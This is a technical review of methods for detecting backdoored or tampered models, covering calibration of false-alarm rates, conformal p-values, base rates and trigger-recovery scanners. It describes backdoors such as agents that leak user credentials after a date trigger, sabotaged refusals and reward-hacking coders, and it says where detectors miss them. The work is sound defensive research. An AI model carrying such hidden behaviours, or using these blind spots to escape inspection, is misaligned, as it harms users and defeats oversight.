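In a follow-up check, the same researchers applied the method to a model they had trained the same way but without a backdoor. Its differences from the reference were smaller overall than those of four backdoored models, and its four highest-scoring groups had no common theme. When they trained a second reference on different prompts, three of the four scores dropped, which suggests they were mostly noise. A few peaks remained, perhaps because the fine-tuning data had neglected those subjects. The result is encouraging, but it rests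 on one clean model and a judgement made by eye.

The method can miss a hidden behaviour that also affects ordinary prompts, because the reference will copy it and the difference will disappear. It can also raise a false alarm when legitimate training concentrated on a narrow subject that the 10,000 prompts don't cover, because the reference can't copy the change and the subject may stand out as a trigger would.

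Haselhorst and colleagues had such a case when they tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Prompts about automated grading ranked first among the 518 groups, but nearly all of the model's extra training had involved grading, so they could not tell whether the score came from the cheating or just from training on that subject. They had a similar difficulty with two models whose refusals of harmful requests had been sabotaged. Two independently trained assistants will differ in how they refuse, and the researchers have no formal way to distinguish that difference from tampering.

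The method gives an inspector a ranked list of subjects to investigate but no threshold for the model as a whole. It requires a separate fine-tuning run for every suspect.

### When legitimate changes look like tampering

Each approach works only if tampering leaves a difference that legitimate training does not. *SilentCall* includes a test in which that difference was too small to use. Its poisoned models are agents that upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. The researchers compared each one with a benign model fine-tuned on the same conversations, without the poisoned copies, on four benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, and XSTest tests whether a model refuses safe requests. The table gives the change in each score from the base model, in percentage points.

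| Benchmark | 4B, benign | 4B, poisoned | 8B, benign | 8B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −5.0 | −8.5 | −11.7 | −11.4 |
| BBQ | −11.0 | −12.6 | −0.9 | −8.6 |
| XSTest | +2.0 | +5.0 | +5.7 | +8.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs | −13.7 | −16.9 | −6.8 | −9.2 |

A detector that flagged any large drop from the base model would also flag the benign models. The poisoned models moved further from the base in seven of the eight comparisons, but they had also trained for about twice as many steps, which could account for most of the difference. The largest gap, on BBQ, appeared at only one model size. The researchers had only one benign model at each size, so they could not rule out ordinary variation between training runs.

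Poisoned and benign models overlap because benchmarks average a model's behaviour over ordinary questions, and the backdoor operates only after a certain date. Both poisoned and benign fine-tuning change that average, but the behaviour that distinguishes them barely affects it, so neither a wider nor a narrower boundary would help.

The same models were easier to separate by weight change, which differed 2.2-fold between the benign and poisoned models at 4B and 1.46-fold at 8B. After an equal number of training steps, the ratios were 1.95 and 1.25, so longer training explained only part of the gap. But the benign 8B model had moved four times as far from its base as the poisoned 4B model had from its own, so a boundary on this feature has to be specific to the base model.

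Whether a ratio of 1.25 is enough depends on how much benign runs vary. If their standard deviation is 5% of the average, the poisoned 8B model is five standard deviations above the average, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch nearly every model like it. If the standard deviation is 20%, the poisoned model is only 1.25 standard deviations above, and the detector would catch about 35% of such models. A few more benign runs would show which figure is closer, and might also show that the study's suggested alarm ratio of 1.3, which the 8B model falls below at equal steps, should be changed.

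Benign models can also resemble tampered ones because both have learned to recognise the same words. For each backdoored model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks tokens by how strongly the fine-tuned weights respond to them. It often ranked the trigger first or second in the backdoored models, and just as high in the controls. A high rank therefore showed that a model had learned to recognise the phrase, but not that the phrase switched on bad behaviour.

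Khilar's test measures how strongly a weight change acts on each token. Khilar's backdoored models had learned harmless decoy phrases as well as the trigger, and the test ranked the trigger above them, so it does more than detect repeated phrases. But a company that fine-tunes a model on its product names also trains it to respond to new phrases. That model could be flagged if none of the clean fine-tunes used to set the boundary did something similar. Including such fine-tunes would widen the boundary for the same kind of change that a trigger makes.

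Declaring the range of benign changes in advance avoids having to learn it from clean examples. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that a fine-tuner commit to a permitted kind of update, such as a limit on its size, its rank or the number of weights it alters. If the fine-tuner claims a LoRA update of rank 8, a verifier rejects any update without that form. This gives a precise boundary, but it certifies only the form of the update. A poisoned LoRA adapter of rank 8 would pass, and Parekh's results suggest that low-rank tampering may also be harder to catch with other detectors.

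When benign and tampered models overlap on one feature, a second feature may separate them. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) examines public language models that had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Removing refusals differs from planting a backdoor, but the study is useful because its 37 benign models were a varied set of real fine-tunes, merges and instruction-tuned models that other people had published.

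The first feature Hurtado measured is the share of each weight change that lies in its single strongest pattern, σ₁²/Σσⱼ². Removing refusals usually produces a high value, but so do some aggressive benign edits. The second feature is how differently the model represents harmful and harmless requests internally, as a fraction of the same difference in its reference model. This fraction is near 1 in an intact model and falls towards 0 when someone removes the refusals. Benign edits that score high on the first feature usually don't change the second.

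Hurtado standardised the two features and added them, then tested the sum on model families not used to set the threshold. The weight feature alone caught 72% of the altered models with 11% false alarms. The sum caught 90%, also with 11% false alarms (95% interval 3% to 22%). Hurtado used labelled examples of altered models to choose the threshold, so this is not a purely outlier-based detector. But the extra detections came from adding the second feature, not from moving the boundary on the weight feature.

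## How should the threshold be set, and can a stated false-alarm rate be trusted?

Hurtado had labelled examples of altered models to help set the threshold. A designer who has only clean models has to set it from those models' scores, usually by one of four rules.

| Rule | Example | Stated false-alarm rate | What it assumes about clean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus k standard deviations | k = 2 | 2.3% | normal, with a known mean and standard deviation |
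| Theoretical quantile | 99.9th percentile of chi-squared | 0.1% | normal features, with a known mean and covariance |
| Empirical quantile | 95th percentile of held-out clean scores | 5% | no particular shape, but a large sample |
| Highest held-out clean score | maximum of n scores | 1/(n + 1) | no particular shape |

All four rules also assume that the suspect, if it is clean, comes from the same population as the clean models behind the threshold.

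### Rates that hold "by construction"

Parekh says the two-standard-deviation rule has a false-alarm rate below 2.5% "by construction". This is right if the scores are normal and the designer knows their mean and standard deviation exactly. But the score is a squared length, which can't be negative and may have a long upper tail. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, the rate would be 5.0%. Without any assumption about the distribution's shape, the rate could be as high as 20%, the limit given by Cantelli's inequality.

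The shape of the distribution matters more as the threshold rises. At three standard deviations above the mean, the false-alarm rate is 0.13% for a normal distribution and 1.8% for an exponential one, about 14 times as high. The lowest stated rates are the least trustworthy because they depend on the tail of the distribution, where the designer has the fewest examples.

Estimating the mean and standard deviation adds more error. Even if the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of two estimated standard deviations flags 7.1% of new clean models when the estimates come from 5 models, 4.4% with 10 and 2.9% with 30.

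A theoretical quantile has the same weaknesses and requires estimating more quantities. The chi-squared cut-off that Pasini and colleagues chose has a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but it flagged 6 of 40 clean models after an extra clean update. Confirming a 0.1% rate with 95% confidence would require testing 2,995 clean models and getting no false alarms.

An empirical quantile requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it can be misleading in small samples. Common software places the 95th percentile of ten clean models' scores between the two highest. The score of a new clean model from the same population exceeds the highest of the ten with probability 1/11 and the second highest with probability 2/11, so the actual false-alarm rate is between 9% and 18% rather than the intended 5%.

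### Exchangeability and the 1/(n + 1) limit

Those fractions come from an argument about ranks. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among n held-out clean models. A clean suspect is exchangeable with those models if shuffling all n + 1 models would leave the joint distribution of their scores unchanged. Each model is then equally likely to have the highest score, so if there are no ties, the chance of a false alarm is 1/(n + 1). Ties can only lower that chance, because the detector flags only scores above the threshold.

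The false-alarm chance is therefore at most 50% with one held-out model, 5% with 19 and 1% with 99. A designer with 20 clean models who wants a 1% rate can't get it from ranks alone. They need either more models or an assumption about how scores are distributed above the highest one seen.

Khilar uses this rule. Only one held-out clean model was available for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so another clean model from the same recipe would have an even chance of exceeding the threshold. All the working Qwen backdoors scored above the threshold, but the lowest score was only 1.34 times the threshold. On SmolLM2, the development model, the lowest was 2.2 times the threshold.

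Exchangeability is a strong condition because it covers everything that affects the score, including the training recipe. Khilar's false alarms on clean models trained at a lower learning rate do not contradict the 1/(n + 1) result, since those models were not exchangeable with the ones used to set the threshold.

Mixing recipes helps, but the number of recipes can matter more than the number of models. Suppose a designer holds out 20 clean models, five from each of four randomly chosen recipes, and the score depends almost entirely on the recipe. A clean suspect from a fifth random recipe has about a 1 in 5 chance of scoring highest, rather than 1 in 21. Training more models from the same four recipes with different random seeds would barely reduce that chance.

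### One calibration set can be unlucky

The limit of 1/(n + 1) holds on average over all the calibration sets a designer might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this may offer little reassurance to a designer who has only one set and will use it to test many suspects. If the held-out scores happen to be low, the threshold is too low for every suspect.

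If the threshold is set at the highest score among n held-out clean models, the true false-alarm rate exceeds x only if none of them scores in the top fraction x of the clean distribution, which has probability (1 − x)ⁿ. With 19 held-out models, the false-alarm rate averages 5%, but it has a 38% chance of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%.

More generally, if the designer aims for a rate α and the scores are continuous, the true rate follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 99 models and α = 5%, l is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-highest score. The average rate is again 5%, but the chance that the true rate exceeds 10% falls to 2.5%.

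Setting the threshold at the highest score among 19 held-out models gives a false-alarm rate of 5% on average. A designer who wants 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5% needs 59 held-out models, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

### What zero false alarms proves

Researchers often report that a detector flagged none of their clean models. Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive an upper limit for the true rate. If the true rate is π and the n cases are independent, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the π for which this chance is 5%:

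π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is also the 95% bound for a threshold set at the highest of n clean scores, because it comes from the same expression.

| Clean models, none flagged | Average rate if the threshold is their maximum | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 6 | 14% | 39% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 7% |
| 99 | 1% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 1% |

A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% above its upper end, so its upper limits are higher, at 46% for 6 models and 9% for 40. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the one-sided 95% bound at 3/n, where n is the number of models. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For 40 models it gives 7.5%, close to the exact 7.2%, but for 6 models it gives 50% instead of 39%.

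The bound still holds if the designer picks the threshold after seeing the clean scores, provided the threshold is at or above the highest of them and the scoring method was fixed beforehand. It does not hold if the designer tries several features or layers and keeps one that raised no false alarms. Suppose ten independent settings each have a true false-alarm rate of 20%. Each setting has a 0.8⁶ = 26% chance of raising no false alarms on six clean models, so there is a 95% chance that at least one of the ten raises none. The designer could then report no false alarms on six models for a detector that will flag one clean model in five.

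Three runs of the same clean model with different random seeds show how stable its score is, but they aren't independent, so they count as only one clean model.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal calibration turns the rank argument into a p-value that works with any anomaly score. Bates and colleagues give low scores to outliers. With high scores for outliers instead, their definition becomes

p = (1 + number of calibration models scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (n + 1).

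The detector flags the suspect if p ≤ α. If the suspect is clean and exchangeable with the calibration models, the chance of a false alarm is at most α. With 19 calibration models and α = 0.05, the detector flags a suspect only if it scores above all 19, which gives p = 1/20 = 0.05. A suspect that scores above only 18 of them has p = 2/20 = 0.10 and passes.

With n clean models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a designer with fewer than 19 can never flag anything at the 5% level. The p-value also doesn't depend on how far the suspect's score is above the highest clean score. With 19 clean models, p is 0.05 whether the suspect's score is 1% above the highest clean score or ten times it.

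If the models are exchangeable and the scores are continuous, the false-alarm chance is close to α. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives its lower limit as (n + 1)α rounded down, divided by n + 1. With 25 calibration models and α = 5%, this limit is 1/26, or 3.8%.

Bates and colleagues protect against an unlucky calibration set by enlarging the p-values so that the stated false-alarm rate holds for at least a chosen share of calibration sets. The larger p-values make it harder to flag a suspect. With 1,000 calibration examples and a share of 90%, one version of their correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

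Sharing a calibration set can also raise the false-alarm rate of tests that combine p-values, such as a test of whether a repository contains any tampered models. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent. P-values that share a calibration set are not, because if the calibration scores happen to be low, every suspect looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues calculate that when the suspects outnumber a large calibration set three to one, Fisher's test at a nominal 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

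### A detector with a certified limit on false alarms

In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) apply conformal calibration to whole image classifiers. They call their detector certified because they prove a limit on its false alarms and a condition under which it is guaranteed to catch a backdoor.

The detector takes one image from each of K classes and makes 1,024 copies of each image, adding Gaussian noise to every copy. For each image, it records the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to each class. It then averages each class's share over the K images and uses the largest average as the anomaly score.

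With four classes and very little noise, every copy stays in its own class, so each class's average is 0.25 and the score is also 0.25. A small, robust trigger puts a region of the target class close to ordinary images. If noise pushes 30% of the copies from the other three classes into that region, and all the target's own copies stay in the target class, the target's average rises to (1 + 3 × 0.3)/4 = 0.475.

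For calibration, Xiang and colleagues train clean "shadow" models on a small set of trusted images. They used 100 such models on most datasets. Because these models learn from less data than the networks under inspection, their scores tend to be higher and include some very high ones, which would push the threshold up and let tampered models through. The detector can therefore treat the m highest of the N calibration scores as outliers and use the p-value

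q = 1 − (1 + min{b, N − m}) / (N − m + 1),

where b is the number of calibration scores below the suspect's. It raises an alarm if q ≤ α.

With m = 0, this p-value omits the 1 that the usual conformal formula adds to the numerator, so it can be zero. Ten shadow models are then enough for an alarm at the 5% level, but the false-alarm chance can be as high as 1/11, or about 9%.

The proof replaces exchangeability with the weaker assumption that shadow models are at least as likely as genuine clean models to score above any given cut-off. If shadow models tend to score higher, false alarms can only become rarer. Xiang and colleagues support the assumption with the scores of both groups on four datasets. Under this assumption, the false-alarm rate for a given calibration set is bounded above by a random variable with distribution Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l), where l is α(N − m + 1) rounded down.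 As N grows, this bound approaches α + (1 − α)m/N.

If the designer drops a fifth of the scores, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 24%. The table gives the average bound for 100 shadow models and the measured results for three kinds of trigger.

| Scores dropped | Shadow models the suspect must outscore | Average of the bound | False alarms, traffic signs | False alarms, house numbers | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | Average detection rate |
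|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 10 | 86 | 14.9% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 76 | 24.8% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 89% |

Dropping scores improved detection on traffic signs and house numbers without any false alarms. On CIFAR-10, it raised detection from 65% to 78%, but the detector flagged a quarter of the clean models, about as many as the bound allows. When Xiang and colleagues instead set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on real clean models, the detector caught 73% of the tampered CIFAR-10 models, five percentage points fewer, with 20 points fewer false alarms.

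The designer also has to decide how many scores to drop, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that this may require prior knowledge. When they trained the shadow models on only 100 images per class, dropping 20 scores caught 58% of the tampered CIFAR-10 models. Dropping 40 caught 72%, with a measured false-alarm rate of 5%, though the proof would have allowed an average of 44%.

The guarantee against misses also depends on the threshold. Let c be the calibrated cut-off, σ the standard deviation of the noise, Δ the largest change the trigger makes to any of the K images, and π the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that the network assigns to the target. The detector must catch the backdoor if

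Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − c) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With c = 0.4 and π = 0.95, the right-hand side is 1.90σ. Lowering c to 0.3 raises it to 2.17σ, so a lower threshold guarantees detection of larger triggers.

### What it costs to silence one false alarm

A designer can also choose a threshold because it is easy to interpret, without promising a false-alarm rate. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies language models that insert an attacker's content whenever they perform a certain task, such as writing verse, so the task itself is the trigger.

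Their detector compares a fine-tuned model with its base using only the models' outputs. It first runs prompts from 141 candidate tasks and picks the three on which the two models' next-word probabilities differ most. It then samples 90 responses per task from each model and looks for words or phrases that appear only in the fine-tuned model's responses. A task's score is the share of the fine-tuned model's responses that contain the most common of these words or phrases. The detector flags the model if any of the three tasks scores at least 0.60, which is also the minimum success rate the researchers require to call an attack successful.

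The main test used 108 poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each was trained on 1,000 benign examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The models differed in their target task, the inserted content and how that content varied. In 53 of them, the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time. A report counted as correct only if the detector flagged the model and identified the right task.

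The clean models formed two separate sets, one of 30 and one of 48. Sun and colleagues sampled responses from each model in three runs, so the table gives three counts.

| Threshold | Correct reports (of 108) | Clean models flagged (of 30) | Clean models flagged (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 65 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| 0.60 | 56 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| 0.70 | 42 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
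| just above 0.80 | 27 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Raising the threshold enough to clear the one false alarm among the 30 clean models also removed 29 of the 56 correct reports, and one of the 48 other clean models was still above the threshold in every run. That model had been trained on a benign task, turning logical statements into sentences, and the training had taught it to repeat the word "record", which it used in 89 or 90 of its 90 responses. The detector measures this kind of repetition, so the model's score was at or near the maximum of 1, and no useful threshold could have cleared it.

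A Qwen model that kept writing "make sure" forced the threshold up, while the 108 poisoned models were all Llama models. A separate threshold for each family would have avoided the increase. But the set of 30 includes only 12 clean Llama models, and even with no false alarms among those 12, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%.

The choice of tasks also affects the false-alarm rate. On the same 30 clean models, the researchers ran 430 tests on tasks fixed in advance, and the highest score was 0.489. A threshold at 0.489 would flag a clean task about once in 431 tests if the tasks in an audit were exchangeable with these. But an audit tests the three tasks that fine-tuning changed most, and the Qwen model scored between 0.74 and 0.80 on one of those. The calibration set therefore has to go through the same selection steps as the suspect model.

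Improving the score reduced false alarms far more than raising the threshold did. The second stage initially flagged 96 of the 430 clean tests because some phrases are common for a task. Comparing the responses with the base model's reduced this to zero. The comparison also reduced the number of poisoned models detected, when the second stage was given the target task, from 107 to 64, but many of the lost detections had probably been triggered by ordinary phrases rather than the attacker's content.

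### A separate ceiling for each layer

Khilar tried another use of clean maxima, putting scores from different layers on the same scale. The method for finding trigger tokens keeps each token's highest score over several sites, where a site is the attention or feed-forward input weights in one layer. But the highest score a clean model produces at a site, called the site's ceiling, ranged from 0.9 to 14.7.

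A site with a high ceiling can therefore outrank one with a real signal. On one backdoored model, the trigger ranked first when Khilar scanned only layers 14, 16 and 18, but not when it scanned layers 0 to 20. The obvious fix seemed to be dividing each site's scores by its ceiling, as measured on a held-out clean model.

The division made the results much worse. On ordinary backdoors, the method ranked a trigger token first in all 8 models before the division and in only 3 afterward. These figures measure how often the method named the trigger, not whether it correctly flagged the model. Khilar tried nine kinds of attack, and the change hurt results on six and helped on none. It was meant to help when the attacker had left the early layers untouched, but in a second run on such models, successes fell from 4 of 8 to 2 of 8.

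One reason is that the ceilings were highest where the trigger signals were strongest. In the feed-forward weights, the ceilings averaged 9.3 over layers 0 to 8 and 3.3 over layers 10 to 20. Suppose a trigger scores 20 in an early layer and an irrelevant token scores 8 in a late one. Dividing by those averages gives 2.2 for the trigger and 2.4 for the irrelevant token, which reverses their ranking. Sites that change more during fine-tuning have both higher ceilings and stronger trigger signals, so dividing by the ceiling reduces the signal as well as the noise.

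The ceilings were also unreliable, since two clean models gave values for the same site that differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0. If a site's ceiling is 5 with one clean model and 15 with another, dividing a score of 20 by the ceiling gives either 4.0 or 1.3, depending on which model the designer held out. A maximum depends on a single extreme value, so a handful of clean fine-tunes can't estimate it well, and setting a separate ceiling for every site requires many such estimates.

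## How likely is a flagged model to be tampered with?

The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on how common tampering is, so it differs from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean models that get flagged. Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models, 100 of them tampered with, and a detector flags 95% of the tampered models and 2% of the clean ones. It flags 95 tampered models and 1,998 clean ones, so only 4.5% of its 2,093 flags are correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, with the same detection rate, reduces the false alarms to about 100 and raises the share of correct flags to 49%.

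### Base rates

Bayes' rule gives the same result for any mix of models. If b is the base rate (the share of models that are tampered), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(tampered | flagged) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

The rule is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of tampering by the likelihood ratio d/f, here 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. This raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:21, which is still low because the starting odds were so low.

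| Share of models tampered | Flags that are right, at 2% false alarms | Flags that are right, at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84% | 99% |
| 1% | 32% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 9% |

Laboratory tests often fall near the top of this table. *BEAGLE* (2023), which studies ways to improve scanners that search for triggers, used equal numbers of tampered and clean models in all its experiments. If 98% of a detector's flags were correct on such a test, only 4.5% would be correct in the repository above at the same error rates.

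The base rate of 0.1% is an assumption, and nobody seems to have published a measured one for tampered weights. The closest figure is for malicious code hidden in model files. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports a scan of 77,974 models from Hugging Face, a public site where users share models. The scanner flagged 23, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. That is about 1 model in 3,400, and the true rate is higher if the scanner missed any. If tampered weights were equally common, a detector that catches 95% of tampered models and falsely flags 2% of clean ones would be right about 1.4% of the models it flags. But the two rates could easily differ, since planting a backdoor usually requires training, unlike hiding code in a file.

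File scanning also shows how too many false alarms can lead users to ignore warnings. JFrog (2025), a software security company, examined every Hugging Face model marked "unsafe" because of code in its pickle file, a format that can run commands when a user opens it. More than 96% were false alarms, many caused by a rule against a Python function that legitimate machine-learning libraries also use. At least 28,000 more models were labeled "suspicious", including one with 3 million downloads a month, and JFrog reports that users ignored the label. One of the "suspicious" models did contain a hidden command that ran a program on the user's computer. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in these figures.

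### Setting the threshold by cost

A detector can be useful even if most of its flags are false alarms. If checking a flagged model takes little work and a missed backdoor would do serious harm, it can be worth checking 20 clean models to find one that has been tampered with.

Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, C_M the cost of a miss, and q the chance that a model with a given score is tampered. Flagging the model costs (1 − q)C_F on average, and passing it costs qC_M. Flagging is cheaper when

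q/(1 − q) > C_F/C_M.

By Bayes' rule, q/(1 − q) equals the likelihood ratio of the score times b/(1 − b). The likelihood ratio is the probability density of that score among tampered models divided by its density among clean ones. The user should therefore flag a model when

likelihood ratio > (C_F/C_M) × (1 − b)/b.

Suppose the operator of a public repository spends $500 checking each flagged model, missing a tampered model costs its users $50,000, and 0.1% of models are tampered with. The cut-off is the ratio of those costs times the odds that a model is clean, which is 0.01 × 999, or about 10. Now suppose a hospital wants to deploy one model from an unfamiliar source. Rejecting a clean model would cost it $50,000 in delay, missing a tampered one would cost $50 million, and the hospital estimates a 1% chance of tampering. Its cut-off is 0.001 × 99, or about 0.1.

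To turn these ratios into thresholds, suppose the anomaly scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for clean models and 3 for tampered ones. The likelihood ratio of a score s is then exp(3s − 4.5).

| | Repository | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio cut-off | 10 | 0.1 |
| Threshold on the score | 2.27 | 0.73 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.2% | 23% |
| Detection rate | 77% | 99% |
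| Flags that are right | 6% | 4% |

The hospital should reject a model unless its score is at least ten times as likely to come from a clean model as from a tampered one, which means a likelihood ratio (tampered to clean) of at most 0.1. Some detectors can never meet this standard. For example, if a detector gives only a yes or no answer, with 80% detection and 2% false alarms, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.98, or about 0.20, so the hospital should reject the model even if it passes. With 95% detection and the same false alarm rate, the ratio is about 0.05, so the hospital can accept a model that passes.

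The repository's decision is just as sensitive to cost. With the detector from the start of this section, which has a ratio of 47.5, the operator would spend about $1.0 million on checks and suffer $250,000 in damage from five misses. Without it, the damage would be $5 million. If a miss cost only $5,000, the cut-off would rise to 100 and the operator would do better without the detector, because the checks would cost more than the damage from all 100 backdoors.

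A designer who has only clean models can't calculate the likelihood ratio but can find its upper limit. No detector catches more than 100% of tampered models, so the ratio for a flag is at most 1/f, where f is the false-alarm rate. If f is 1%, which takes 99 held-out clean models to support even on average, the ratio is at most 100. With a base rate of 0.1%, at most about 9% of flags are then correct, even if the detector catches every tampered model.

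### Clean models with triggers of their own

A second detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If each caught 95% of tampered models and flagged 2% of clean ones, both would flag about 90 of the 100 tampered models and 40 of the clean ones, so 69% of the models flagged by both would be tampered with. But detectors tend to flag the same clean models, sometimes because those models do contain something like a backdoor.

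Such natural backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, come from ordinary training data. A network trained on aerial photographs may learn that a football pitch indicates a school, because schools have pitches more often than military bases do. An adversary could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it.

The TrojAI evaluators looked for such models by counting the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged. They found 126 among the 1,730 clean models in the first twelve rounds, or 7%. In nine of the rounds, the share was between 4% and 14%. Chance could explain some of this. If four independent detectors each flagged 10% of clean models, two or more would agree on 5% of them. But the misjudged models also had things in common. In one round, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible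 datasets. In several rounds, the misjudged models tended to have stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. These patterns didn't appear in every round, and the detectors may simply have performed poorly on unfamiliar data.

The evaluators also searched traffic-sign networks directly for small patches that worked like triggers. After they excluded rediscovered planted triggers, no small patch placed on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always work. They saw no evidence that natural trojans had distorted the programme's results. But this round was poorly suited to finding the cause of false alarms, because at least half of the detectors had misjudged only 1 of its 108 clean models.

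Other clean networks have much stronger natural triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes a patch covering 0.9% of the image that made a clean photograph classifier give the same chosen label to 94% of 50,000 test images. A planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" to positive film reviews made another model classify 90% of them as negative. The traffic-sign networks may have resisted natural triggers better because many of them had undergone adversarial training.

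With language models, part of the problem is defining a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that putting "Respond Spanish:" before a request makes a model answer in Spanish. This fits the usual description of a backdoor, because a short phrase switches on a particular behaviour, but the model is just following an instruction. They argue that a model contains a nearly infinite number of such behaviours, so a search for arbitrary backdoors will produce many false alarms. They conclude that a defender has to know what the attacker wanted. This is probably too strong for outlier detection in general, since a change in the weights can be suspicious before anyone knows what it does. The argument applies better to what happens after a model is flagged, when a person must at some point decide whether the model should have that behaviour.

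### Confirming a flag

The most convincing check is to find the trigger and test it on the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which uses this check in reaching its verdict. The scanner relies on the fact that backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects the pieces of text that recur in these outputs and tests short sequences from them as possible triggers. A sequence ranks highly if it receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, makes the model's output more predictable, and makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

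The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and runs each with a set of ordinary prompts. For backdoors with a fixed output, it measures the similarity among the model's answers to 24 simple questions, with and without the candidate, and flags the model if the two values differ by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure programs.

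Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 with a fixed output and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to show how the scanner would do in a large repository. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. At that rate, if 0.1% of models were backdoored, fewer than 1 in 200 flagged models would be backdoored.

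However, this scanner gives a string with each flag, which users can try on the model instead of relying on the false-alarm rate alone. The string can work without matching the real trigger exactly. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure programs.

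The doubling rule can mislead when insecure programs are rare. If 2 programs in 50 are insecure without the candidate and 5 in 50 with it, the candidate passes the test, but chance could easily produce that difference, especially for the best of ten candidates. A user can check this by testing the best candidate again on new prompts.

The scanner does not need the attacker's goal to search for triggers, but its last step measures two specific kinds of behaviour, which gives some support to Hughes and colleagues. The scanner could also confirm a harmless trigger. For example, the instruction "Reply only with yes" would make any model that follows it give identical answers, and someone would have to read the string to see that nothing was wrong.

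A string that produces harmful behaviour may not be the one the attacker planted. Hughes and colleagues trained models to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger was present, then tried about 12,000 tokens on each model. The planted trigger usually worked well, but so did many other tokens, and in one Qwen model the planted one ranked near the middle. The fine-tuning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. Running the same strings on the base model would help, since a string that works equally well on both isn't evidence that fine-tuning added a backdoor.

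High scores from BAIT, the scanner that searches for an attacker's output, need the same scrutiny. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* reports that some tokens led to harmless code that scored higher than the attacker's real target. Bullwinkel and colleagues had the same problem and needed a second language model to judge whether the recovered text was suspicious.

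Running a second check on flagged models can make the remaining flags much more reliable. Suppose the check confirms 80% of the tampered models that the first detector flagged and 0.5% of the clean ones. Of the 2,093 flagged models, it confirms 76 tampered and 10 clean, so 88% of confirmed flags are correct. This assumes that the check's errors are unrelated to the detector's. If natural triggers caused the false alarms, the check will confirm many more than 0.5% of them.

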